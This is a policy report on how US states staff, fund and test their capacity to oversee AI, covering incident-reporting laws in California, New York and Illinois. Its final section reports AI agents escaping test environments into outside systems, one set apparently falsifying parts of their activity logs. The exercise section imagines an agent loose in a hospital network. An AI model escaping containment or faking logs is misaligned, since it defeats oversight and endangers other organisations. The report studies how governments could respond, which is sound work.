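Only 22% of state security chiefs thought their staff had the necessary skills, down from 47% two years earlier. But the share who named a shortage of candidates among their five main barriers also fell, from half in 2022 to 22% in 2026. NASCIO and Deloitte suggest that states can now find qualified people more easily but lack the budget or authorized positions to hire enough of them.

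States increasingly buy cybersecurity skills instead of hiring staff who have them. The share of states paying outside firms to do at least part of their incident response rose from 27% in 2022 to 65% in 2026. One state security chief wrote that the state had no security operations center of its own and paid vendors for that work. An AI oversight office could also hire outside experts, so counting its employees might understate what it can do. But an assessor would need to read the contract to see how quickly the experts must respond and whether their firm also works for AI developers.

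The survey is a limited guide to AI oversight. It measures confidence, which may have fallen because attackers improved rather than because state teams got worse. The respondents also run the offices that would gain from a bigger budget. The questions about AI mostly concern a state's own security. For example, 94% of the security chiefs help write security policies for generative AI, and all but one use generative AI in their security work or plan to.

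The published results also don't show how any single state answered or how large its security team is. Of the respondents, 19% worked for governments with annual budgets of $1 billion to $10 billion, and 35% for governments with budgets of more than $50 billion. A national average across governments of such different sizes can't establish whether Wyoming or Texas is ready.

### Technologists in attorney general offices

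An attorney general's staff is a more direct sign of whether a state could investigate an AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* describes offices hiring technologists, investigators, privacy analysts and auditors, some from the federal government and large technology companies. But resources are limited and vary by state, and offices have had to divide them among competing issues.

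Virginia shows why an assessor should ask what each staff member does. Its attorney general has about 585 full-time staff, and 16 of them work in groups that deal with technology. Six of the 16 are lawyers who advise state agencies on buying technology, and another six work on computer crime. The other four, two of them lawyers, work in the consumer privacy unit, which investigates companies under state and federal privacy laws. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) recommended a new technology unit of 11 people, including the office's first technologist.

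Colorado's attorney general set up a technology and privacy unit in January 2025, with posts for three lawyers, a cybersecurity fellow and a technologist. In July the unit was still recruiting the technologist, the only technical post meant to help enforce the state's AI law. That law, one of the most ambitious in the country, was then due to take effect the following February. Colorado's office told Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) that Oregon, Massachusetts and Delaware had each hired a technologist, which shows that a state with only about a million people, like Delaware, can get ahead of much larger ones.

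A technologist is useful well before a case reaches court. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) advises state enforcers to involve one when they draft a subpoena, review evidence or design a remedy. Without that help, a lawyer might ask a developer for its "safety testing" and receive a polished summary instead of the raw results that contain the useful evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues, all former technology chiefs at federal agencies, also suggest that an office without technologists could borrow staff from the state's digital service team, consult a local university, or ask for help from U.S. Digital Response, which assists governments free of charge. An assessor should give some credit for such arrangements, but only if the office can name the person who would come and has settled the terms before an emergency.

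The salaries in the Virginia proposal could make recruitment hard. The technologist would earn $110,000 a year before benefits, slightly less than the unit's senior lawyer. For the equivalent job, Colorado wanted either eight years of relevant experience or a degree and four years of experience. People with that background can also work for the companies the state would investigate. Pay is only part of the problem. State security chiefs were asked for the top three factors that attract and keep cybersecurity staff, and 53% chose the opportunity to serve the state and 37% a competitive salary.

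### How California miscounted its own AI

California is home to several frontier developers and has more technical talent nearby than most states, but it failed to count the high-risk systems in its own agencies.

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to report each year on agencies' "high-risk automated decision systems". These assist or replace human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as those about jobs, education, health care or criminal justice. For the first report, the department sent the definition to 204 agencies and reminded them every week until the deadline. Of these, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

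Two of the agencies that replied had well-known systems. The corrections department had for at least a decade used software called COMPAS to score prisoners. The Employment Development Department's fraud detection system paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020 (KPBS, *California admits using high-risk AI*, 2026).

The second report, published in June 2026, listed six systems in use. Three belonged to the corrections department, including one that predicts whether a prisoner will face a felony arrest within three years of release. The highest score excludes a prisoner from the state's community reentry programmes. The California State University system reported software that monitors remote exams and a tool that detects AI-written work. The sixth was the unemployment fraud detector.

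Nearly all of these systems had been in use for years. The main change was that officials questioned agencies about their answers. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), officials asked whether a system's automated features were switched on, whom its output affected, and whether staff acted on a score immediately or weighed it with other evidence. The better count arrived more than five months after the law's 1 January deadline for the report.

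In *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Siegel Singh (2026) blames the first result on a shortage of technical talent and an ad hoc process. She is partly right, but the follow-up questions that corrected the count required persistence more than advanced expertise. Many federal agencies also failed to disclose every use of AI at first, even though they had received more guidance.

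The legal definition was also hard to apply. Siegel Singh lists seven publicly known uses of AI in California's government as evidence against the first report, but only the unemployment fraud detector appears in the second. Six agencies reported high-risk systems in the second survey, then decided that theirs didn't qualify. One was the Department of Finance, whose use of AI to analyse bills is also on Siegel Singh's list.

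The inventory's count of six therefore covers only the systems that agencies agreed to call high-risk, and each agency still makes that decision for itself. KPBS also notes that the inventory omits several generative AI projects, including Poppy, an assistant for state employees, and the university system's contract for ChatGPT. Some of these may fall outside the definition, but an outsider can't tell without knowing how staff use them.

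The 97% response rate measured only how many agencies had filled in a form, although it made the first count look thorough. California could make the same mistake with incident reports. If developers report nothing for a year, it might be because nothing serious happened or because they read the definition of a critical safety incident narrowly. Officials would have to ask follow-up questions to find out.

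### The loss of a common yardstick

States have no shared measure of their capacity for AI oversight. The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review*, which the federal government recently stopped requiring. State, local, tribal and territorial governments use it each year to assess their own security programmes anonymously on a scale from 1 to 7, with 5 as the recommended level. The 2024 review covered 4,151 organisations, 85% of them local.

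From 2022 to 2024, governments that received money from the main federal cybersecurity grant programme for states had to complete the review. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) dropped this requirement for 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Key Changes* (2025). In June 2026, FEMA told recipients of its tribal cybersecurity and homeland security grants that they also no longer had to complete it, according to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* explains that the change also covers grants made under earlier notices. FEMA may require a different assessment later.

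The review could not have certified a state for AI oversight, because participants scored themselves, the results were anonymous, and the questions were about the security of participants' own systems. It was mainly useful for showing trends across a large group that answered the same questions each year. Those trends will be harder to read now that grant recipients can opt out. If the weakest governments stop taking part, the average score could rise without any government improving.

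A review of AI oversight could use the common questions and add lessons from California's second inventory. Someone outside the agency should check a sample of the answers, and the results should include the state's name.

### A readiness test

No federal agency certifies states for AI oversight, so a state's own auditor or a team from other states would have to carry out the test. The assessor would make six requests, each for something that the state can show:

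1. Name the AI companies that must answer to the state, and the laws that oblige them.
2. Show a record or test result that the state obtained from an AI company in the past year, and explain what officials did with it.
3. Name the person who would read a technical incident report tonight, and the person who would do it if the first were away.
4. Reproduce a failure that a resident reported in a public AI product.
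5. Show the budget for this work for the next two years.
6. Pick one of the state's own figures about AI, and let the assessor check it against an outside source.

The pass mark should depend on the task. A state would need incident reports from frontier developers if it had promised to respond to those incidents, but it could manage without them if it only handled consumer complaints.

California does well on the first request because of SB 53. The assessor should make the second and third requests at the Office of Emergency Services, where developers' incident reports arrive, because an AI expert elsewhere in the state government is little help if nobody in that office knows to call them. California would have failed the sixth request in 2025 and done better in 2026, although the assessor could reasonably question some of the systems that agencies withdrew.

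Delaware has no frontier AI law, so developers have no duty under state law to send it incident reports. It can investigate under its consumer protection law, and its technologist could help decide what to ask for, so it could probably handle an ordinary complaint about a chatbot. The third request may be the hardest for Delaware, because if it has only one technologist, a resignation would leave the office without technical staff. Public information doesn't show whether either state could handle the fourth or fifth request.

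The assessor would then run a live exercise. State officials probably know the format, since the federal cybersecurity agency held 60 exercises with states in 2024, up from more than 30 the year before (StateTech, 2025). Federal support for these exercises has since shrunk, but a short tabletop exercise costs little. Counting exercises is a poor test, however. FEMA's 2025 grant rules set a target for the percentage of participating governments that hold one each year, and a government could count toward that target by holding a rehearsed exercise that taught nobody anything.

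In California, the exercise could begin late on a Friday with an unannounced report to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer writes that one of its AI agents left a test environment and entered a hospital's network. The developer doesn't say whether the agent is still running or how the company knows what the agent did. An engineer plays the developer and answers only the questions that officials ask.

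Officials have two hours to put someone in charge, warn the hospital and find out whether the agent still has access. They should also ask the developer to preserve its logs, and know which law they would use if it refused. Halfway through, the assessor sends the most technically skilled official home. An observer records what each person decided and when, so that nobody has to rely on participants' memories of how well it went.

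Delaware's exercise should start with a call from the hospital, because the developer would send its report to California. The hospital knows only that an unfamiliar program has been using its passwords. Delaware officials must work out that AI may be involved, identify the developer, and get the report from California or the company. If they don't know whom to call in California's government, the two states could fix that in an afternoon.

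A good result soon goes out of date because staff leave. In 2024, state security chiefs had been in their jobs for less than two years on average, according to NASCIO and Deloitte, and a small AI team could change just as quickly. The assessor should therefore repeat the test every year with a different incident.

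## Costing the work and deciding who pays

A state can get through much of a readiness test with borrowed experts and one energetic official, but it needs a budget to keep up the work for years. The three frontier AI laws gave state agencies new duties without any federal money. People often call such duties unfunded mandates, but federal law defines the term much more narrowly, excluding nearly everything the states now do on AI.

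### What counts as an unfunded mandate

In ordinary use, an unfunded mandate is a duty that one government places on a lower one without providing the money to carry it out. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* defines a federal mandate on other governments more strictly, as a provision that imposes an "enforceable duty" on them or cuts the money authorised for an existing duty without reducing the duty to match. Conditions on federal aid and duties that come with joining a voluntary federal programme generally don't count.

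If Congress required every employer that screens job applicants with AI, including state agencies, to test the software each year, that would be a mandate on the states, and an unfunded one unless Congress covered the cost. Authorising the money would not be enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021), the law must also provide for what happens if later appropriations fall short. Either the duty shrinks or ends, or Congress passes a new law to keep it as an unfunded mandate. A federal order requiring states to investigate AI incidents would also fit the definition, but it would probably fail under the rule against commandeering before its cost became an issue.

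Suppose Congress offered each state $1 million a year on condition that it ran an incident office costing $2 million. A state that accepted would have to pay the other $1 million itself, but this would not legally be a mandate because the state could have refused. A federal advisory commission on relations between levels of government defended that view in 1984. By 1994 it had changed its mind because many states depended too heavily on federal grants to turn them down. The earlier view still seems right for a small new AI grant, though the later one better fits a grant like the $1.42 billion California received for broadband.

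The third case is a state legislature that gives its own agency a job without an appropriation. This isn't an unfunded mandate in either sense, because no lower government is involved, although the effect on the agency's staff may be the same. California came close to this with SB 53. In August 2025 the state's Department of Justice reported that it could not carry out the bill without new money, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). Siegel Singh argues that states commonly pass complex technology laws and leave agencies to apply them without enough staff or expertise. State legislators can fix this themselves, whereas a true federal mandate needs a remedy from Congress.

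### The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act

Congress passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act in 1995 after years of complaints from state and local officials. The Act requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate what a bill's mandates would cost state, local and tribal governments in total. If the unfunded cost in any year exceeds a threshold, a member can object, and the chamber must then vote on whether to go ahead. Congress can therefore still pass unfunded mandates. The threshold started at $50 million and rises with inflation. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025* (Crews, 2025), a survey of regulation from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, puts it at $100 million. Federal agencies must also estimate the cost of expensive rules. A pending bill, for which CBO (2026) lists a cost estimate, would require them to publish an analysis with each major rule.

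The Act exempts laws on constitutional rights, discrimination, national security, treaties, emergency aid, grant accounting and parts of Social Security. Several of these exemptions could apply to AI laws. Congress could present a duty to report dangerous models as a national security measure, or a rule on biased hiring software as a discrimination law. The Act also exempts rules from independent regulators, such as the two commissions that President Trump's executive order asked to act against state AI laws.

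Cost estimates also penalise states that act first, because they exclude what a state already spends on the same activity under its own laws. If Congress copied California's incident reporting into a national requirement, the estimate would leave out California's existing spending on it. The Act also has no effect when Congress does nothing, as with frontier AI.

From 1996 to 2020, the CBO sent Congress 14,381 cost estimates. It identified a mandate on other governments in 1,615 of them, and one above the threshold in 127. Members raised 67 objections under the Act. Only three succeeded, all blocking proposals to raise the minimum wage, which states have to pay as employers, but Congress still raised it in 1996 and 2007. Between 2009 and 2016, House members often used the procedure to get ten minutes of debate on an unrelated complaint.

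State officials say the Act works mainly as a deterrent, and in some documented cases sponsors rewrote bills to get under the threshold. Only 16 laws with mandates above it passed between 1996 and 2019, which gives their view some support. But in 2008 the National Conference of State Legislatures complained that Congress had shifted at least $131 billion in costs to the states over five years. The Act seems to have discouraged expensive direct orders while leaving Congress free to shift costs through grant conditions, funding cuts and small mandates. Of the 457 mandates that Congress enacted between 2006 and 2019, 424 fell below the threshold.

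### REAL ID

The REAL ID Act of 2005 cost states billions of dollars, although the federal government did not consider it a mandate. Congress passed it without hearings as part of a bill that funded the Iraq war and tsunami relief, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Real ID deadline delayed* (2007). The Act sets minimum standards for state driver's licences, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended, and bars federal agencies from accepting licences that fall short. A state could ignore the standards, but its residents would eventually be unable to use their licences to board a plane.

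In 2006 three associations of state officials estimated that the Real ID Act would cost states $11 billion over five years, according to Government Technology's *Study Says Real ID Act Will Cost $11 Billion, be Logistics Nightmare*. About $8.5 billion of that was for re-enrolling the country's 250 million licence and identity card holders (Transport Topics' *Real ID Act Will Cost States More Than $11 Billion, Says Report*). In March 2007 the Department of Homeland Security gave a higher estimate of $14.6 billion.

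Ten months later DHS (2008) had cut its estimate to $3.9 billion, mainly by giving states longer to issue new cards to older people. Much of the original cost therefore came from the timetable, and a federal government that won't pay for a duty can still make it cheaper by allowing more time. The estimates for states left out most of the cost to the public. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Office of the Secretary* (2008), a review by Congress's audit office, puts the total cost at $9.9 billion over 11 years, including $5.2 billion for applicants' time and expenses.

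Estimates of the federal contribution range from $90 million to about $360 million. DHS gave the higher figure, but $280 million of it was general homeland security money that states could have spent on something else. State associations counted $90 million, less than 3% of the projected cost, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *State Groups Acknowledge Final Real ID Regulations*. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours tighter immigration controls, later put the grants at $176 million in *REAL ID Implementation*. Even the highest estimate covers only 9% of $3.9 billion.

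DHS argued that REAL ID was not an unfunded mandate because it bound federal agencies, not the states. It also said the 1995 Act would not apply anyway because the rule served national security. The department conceded that many states might find refusal "an unattractive option". The CBO, by contrast, had counted the licence standards in a 2004 law as a mandate above the Act's cost threshold.

Federal agencies were supposed to stop accepting substandard licences in May 2008. DHS allowed states extensions to December 2009 and then to May 2011, and more delays followed, including some during the pandemic. Enforcement at airports began on 7 May 2025, twenty years after the Act passed. In January 2024, only 56% of licences and identity cards met the standard, and in 22 states the figure was below 40%, according to TSA's *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable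 by Federal Agencies* (2025). That rule let agencies phase in enforcement until May 2027.

As the REAL ID deadline approached, some states extended licensing office hours, while others asked for looser rules or another extension (Route Fifty's *REAL ID enforcement deadline looms for states* (2025)). By the deadline, every state was issuing compliant cards and 81% of travellers had acceptable identification, according to DHS figures reported by the law firm Fredrikson. The remaining travellers faced extra screening and possible delays (TSA (2025)).

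The shortage of money explains only part of this. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) describes early resistance to the law, even though the law did not create a national identity card. States also didn't know what they would have to do until DHS published draft rules in 2007, and some returned grant money unspent. DHS thought that past extensions had led people to expect another one.

Over those twenty years, a federal standard with little money behind it did improve what states do, but very slowly. GAO's *Driver's License Security* (2012) reports that every state was checking applicants' Social Security numbers online by 2012. That pace may be tolerable for driver's licences, but an AI incident office that took even five years to open would face models quite unlike the ones its designers had in mind.

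### The food-aid cost shift

States can also lose federal money for work they already do. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. The federal government has long paid for all of the regular benefits and half of states' costs of running the programme. H.R. 1, a tax and spending law enacted in July 2025, raises the state share of administrative costs from 50% to 75%, starting on 1 October 2026. A state then has to spend 50% more of its own money to do the same work.

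From October 2027, the law also makes states with high error rates pay part of the cost of benefits. States with error rates below 6% of spending will owe nothing. The others will owe between 5% and 15% of benefit costs, though some of the states with the highest rates will start paying later. This gives states a strong reason to check applications more carefully just as the federal government pays less for the checking.

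In California, county staff do most of this work. The state's 2026 budget provides $420 million for county eligibility work related to H.R. 1, including $223 million for CalFresh, the state's version of SNAP, according to the *2026 Budget Act Budget Action Bulletin* (2026) from CSAC, the association that represents the counties. CSAC puts the net increase for CalFresh in 2026-27 closer to $180 million. The counties have until June 2029 to spend the money, but it is a one-time payment and the cut in the federal share is permanent. The budget gives counties nothing for the medical care of people who lose health coverage under the same law, so some of the cost that Congress shifted to the state now falls on local government.

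California's government says it is short of money, even though the state is rich. Its revenues were stronger than expected in 2026, but it was losing billions of dollars in federal funding, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *First Look Understanding the Governor's 2026-27 May Revision*. A poorer state might have to fund oversight with money from another service or let applicants wait longer.

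The 1995 Act offers little protection against cuts like this. In 2006, Congress ended federal matching payments for some child support spending, even though the CBO had counted the change as a mandate that would cost states more than $100 million a year.

Federal funding for state AI oversight could also shrink. Suppose Congress agreed to pay half the cost of state AI offices, much as it does for workplace safety. A state with a $2 million AI office would then pay $1 million. If Congress later cut its share to a quarter, the state would need another $500,000 a year to keep the same staff.

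### An illustrative staffing budget

A state that hired eight specialists at $250,000 each, including benefits and overheads, would pay $2 million a year whatever its size. If the fifty states instead shared a team of 60 at the same rate, the total would be $15 million a year. The table shows what three states would pay if they all split that cost by population. All these figures are illustrative.

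| State population | Own team of eight | Cost per resident | Share of a joint team of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million | $2 million | $0.05 | $1.7 million |
| 6 million | $2 million | $0.33 | $265,000 |
| 0.7 million | $2 million | $2.86 | $31,000 |

The $250,000 figure is close to what California expected to pay per person. Its Department of Justice estimated that carrying out an early version of SB 53 would cost $2 million a year for eight lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, including outside consultants. Engineers who can test frontier models would probably cost more, and they would also need computing power. A lawsuit adds the cost of expert witnesses and court time. In California, the courtroom alone costs about $1,000 an hour.

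Round-the-clock cover would also take up most of an eight-person team. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk day and night takes more than four full-time staff, or about five allowing for holidays, which would leave three for everything else. A small team would have to put staff on call at night instead and hope that two serious incidents didn't happen at once.

Fifty separate teams would cost $100 million a year, which is the threshold for an objection under the 1995 Act. A federal requirement for six specialists in each state would cost $75 million, too little for an objection under the Act.

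The joint team saves $85 million by employing 60 people instead of 400. But in a national emergency, all fifty states would want its help at once, and some would have to wait even with an agreed order of priority. A mistake in the team's testing method would affect every member, whereas separate teams might catch one another's errors. If a few large states stopped paying, every member would lose capacity.

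Some work is also hard to hand to outsiders. Developers must send summaries of their internal risk assessments to California in confidence, so the state would need legal authority to share them with a joint team. Only a state's own officials can use its investigative powers, and they have to know enough to ask the team useful questions. If each state kept one specialist for this, the total would rise to $27.5 million, still much less than $100 million. This seems a better plan than either extreme. Two specialists per state would bring the total to $40 million and provide cover when one is away.

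### What the three states pay or charge

California's budget papers are the clearest evidence of what a frontier AI law costs a state. Under the August 2025 version of SB 53, the attorney general would have received incident reports, and the Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. In early September, legislators moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

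*SB 53* (2025), a California Legislature analysis of the amended bill, estimated that the emergency office's work might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, plus the cost of setting up the reporting system. It estimated that the Department of Justice's enforcement staff would cost at least a few hundred thousand dollars.

The governor's budget for 2026-27 proposed roughly the reverse. The Department of Justice would get eight posts and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years. The emergency office would get two posts and $618,000 a year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The two amounts total about 7 cents per resident. The administration said late amendments had kept the emergency office's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis, although the September analysis included an estimate.

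The Department of Justice's request closely resembles its August estimate, made when it still expected to receive the incident reports. The funding may reflect an old version of the bill. A state can avoid this by asking each agency for a new estimate whenever a late amendment moves a duty from one agency to another.

Two people can build a reporting system, but they can't monitor it around the clock. The emergency office had 1,914 posts in the proposed budget, so someone will answer the phone at night, but that person may not be able to assess a report about an AI model. The same budget proposed three posts to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The two staffing levels are not fully comparable, because California evacuates people from wildfires every year and may go years without a critical safety incident.

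New York requires large frontier developers to pay a proportionate share of what it costs the Department of Financial Services to administer their disclosures (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The department already funds much of its supervision of banks and insurers in a similar way. If its new AI office cost $2 million and five developers split that equally, each would pay $400,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the state's $500 million revenue threshold.

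Illinois's audit requirement makes developers pay some of the cost of checking, but the attorney general will still need someone who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one. Staffing figures for New York and Illinois are harder to find than California's, so it isn't yet clear whether either state has budgeted enough to enforce its law.

### Choosing a source of money

A state can pay for AI oversight from general taxes, fees on developers, penalties or federal grants. Each has a different weakness.

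| Source | Stability | Independence | Fairness to small states |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxes | Depends on each year's budget | No reliance on industry, but politicians can cut an unpopular office | Poor, because few residents share a fixed cost |
| Developer fees | Good while the law stands, though few companies pay | Good if the fee is compulsory and follows the office's costs | Good if states charge jointly |
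| Penalties | Poor | Rewards cases that bring in money | Mixed, since small states can join larger states' cases |
| Federal grants | Poor without a long-term commitment | Depends on the conditions | Good if every state gets a minimum amount |

General taxes suit a large state best, because a state of 0.7 million people would pay about 56 times as much per resident as California for the same team. Even in California, the funding isn't secure. The June 2026 budget agreement balanced the state's General Fund for two years but only reduced the deficits expected after that, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). In a bad year, an AI office could be easy to cut if its only visible result is that no disasters have happened.

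Funding an oversight office from penalties makes the companies at fault pay, but an office that works well may deter violations and so lose its income. The maximum penalty under SB 53 would cover less than half a year of the Department of Justice's proposed costs, and a case could take much longer than that.

A fund built from past penalties can cover shortfalls in bad years if legislators don't use it for other purposes. California has such a fund for consumer protection cases, but the state borrowed $280 million from it over two years to support the general budget, with no mandatory repayment date. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million at the end of 2024-25 to $1.9 million two years later. The governor's budget relied on the same fund to pay for four new positions to enforce another AI law, on transparency.

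Federal grants could help small states most, since Congress can guarantee each state a minimum, but they also carry the greatest political risk. The dispute over broadband money showed that grant conditions can affect state technology law, and the food-aid change showed that Congress can halve a long-standing federal share in a single bill.

Developer fees are the best source of funding for the technical work. Frontier developers create the need for it and can afford it, and a fee tied to the office's costs doesn't depend on finding violations. A regulator may go easy on the companies that fund it, especially if they can stop paying or switch to another regulator, so the fee should be compulsory and developers should have no say in its size. Revenue from a handful of companies could still fall sharply if one of them failed. Congress could also abolish the fee by preempting the state law behind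 it, and the lost revenue would probably be too small to cross the threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995.

Small states would do better to charge one joint fee than fifty separate ones. If ten developers split the $15 million cost of the joint team equally, each would pay $1.5 million, or 0.3% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A fee proportional to revenue would cost the smaller developers less.

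General taxes should still pay for the one or two specialists in each state, because they will also work on consumer complaints and the state's own AI, which have little to do with frontier developers. Penalty money can go into a reserve for lawsuits, with a law against borrowing from it. Federal grants are safest for one-time costs such as building a reporting system or training staff, since the state keeps the benefits if the grant ends.

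## Receiving and responding to AI incidents

California's governor proposed two posts in the state's emergency office for people who would read AI incident reports. But much of the work that makes a report useful happens elsewhere, and it starts when a developer notices that something has gone wrong. The table shows the stages from that point to the final check that the remedy worked.

| Step | Who acts | Skill needed | How failure would show |
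|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developer | Monitoring what models do, including in tests | The victim notices first |
| Decision to report | Developer's engineers and lawyers | Applying a legal definition to incomplete facts | The state learns of the incident from the news |
| Filing | Developer | Writing a plain account before the investigation ends | The report is late, or too vague to act on |
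| Triage | State office that receives the report | Recognising a danger that is still going on | An urgent report waits over a weekend |
| Technical assessment | State staff and outside experts | Reading logs and questioning engineers | The state can only repeat the company's account |
| Warning others | State and information-sharing groups | Knowing who is exposed and what officials may share | The same fault hurts a second victim |
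| Containment | Developer and owners of affected systems | Cutting off access while keeping services running | The model gets back in |
| Follow-up | State office and attorney general | Checking that promised changes happened | The same failure recurs months later |

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. California was the only state with a law on frontier AI incidents in force, so these cases were the first real trial of state incident response.

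### Detection and the decision to report

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an automated attack had broken into its systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to an OpenAI test. OpenAI then said publicly that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off.

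OpenAI had some earlier warning. It acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru said the company had searched about 141,000 of its test logs. It found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open. Meta disclosed a similar incident. By November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents".

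The number of known incidents depends partly on how hard companies look for them. A state can't watch a developer's internal tests, but when one company discovers a new kind of failure, officials can ask other companies to search their records for it.

A company that detects an incident may not have to report it. California's definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told the hearing that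 the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

The one other trigger for a mandatory report is dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may be narrower than that. New York's matching clause, as IRMI reproduces it, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but according to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks more like deception. The conduct must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that it didn't. But the question is close enough that a state should want its own engineers and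 lawyers to examine it before accepting a company's answer.

The definition also has a gap for less powerful models. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving them, and one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model.

OpenAI has asked California to widen its law to cover conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would cover cases like Hugging Face's, but it might miss an agent that shut down a water pump without reading anything confidential. In November, the governor's advisers also recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order shutdowns.

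Cal OES has a reasonable argument for some limit on which incidents companies must report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. Two officials could easily miss an urgent report among hundreds of minor ones. A simple compromise would require a prompt report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, and a periodic list of escapes that stayed inside the company.

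### Deadlines in three states

This example shows how much the three deadlines can differ. Suppose a developer covered by all three laws is using an agent to manage its computing jobs. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company's monitoring shows that the agent has reached an outside network. Engineers cut the agent's internet access and start investigating.

At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, an ambulance service in Illinois calls the developer. The service's dispatch software failed on Sunday night, a patient was injured during the delay, and the software's records contain the developer's network address. The developer now has good reason to believe that its agent caused the injury, and its engineers confirm this at noon on Thursday.

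| State | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock | Due in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Friday 5 March, 3 p.m. |
| New York | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred | Sunday 7 March, noon |
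| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Friday 19 March |

The Illinois rule comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's 72-hour deadline comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). When the 72 hours start comes from Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which predates the final amendments of March 2026. If New York also counts from a reasonable belief, its report is due on Friday too. California's deadline moves to 17 March if the company "discovered" the incident when the ambulance service called.

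Illinois could therefore learn of the incident two weeks before California, even if the developer's headquarters are in San Francisco. Reports to Illinois are also the hardest to postpone, because a company that must report only what it has determined can gain time by investigating slowly.

When an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California and Illinois give the developer a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. If the engineers also found, at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, a copy of the agent still running on a rented server with the ambulance service's passwords, the developer would have until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to report it.

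In California that authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency that has jurisdiction and suits the incident, and need not be Cal OES, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. Wilson Sonsini describes a similar rule in Illinois. A developer could therefore comply by calling a police department that doesn't know the model, while the state's AI specialists wait for the ordinary report. States should ask developers to copy the specialist office on every emergency notice, and give local police a number to call if they receive such a notice.

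If the ambulance delay had hurt nobody, probably none of the three reporting deadlines would apply, even if the agent had entered the same network with the same passwords. The states would then depend on the company to volunteer the information.

Even a 72-hour deadline is too slow to help the first victim of a fast attack. The Hugging Face intruder carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Early reports mainly help the next potential victims, and they will contain mistakes because the company is still investigating. Fifteen days gives a company time to write a more complete account, but that is a long time for other ambulance services to go without a warning. A state can get both an early warning and a more complete account by requiring a brief notice within 72 hours and a fuller report later.

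### Triage and technical assessment

California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as reportable, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. New York's law lists the same items. A developer could provide all of this information without saying whether the model is still running. Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public, but the statute doesn't set a time limit for either.

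The statute appears to let Cal OES ask for more information. For triage, the most useful questions are whether the model can still reach the affected system, who else might be exposed, what evidence the company has preserved, and which engineer officials can reach by phone that night. If the model still has access, officials should call the engineer immediately. If access has ended but an outside organisation was harmed, they should still warn others who might be exposed that day. An incident that stayed inside the company can usually wait until the next working day.

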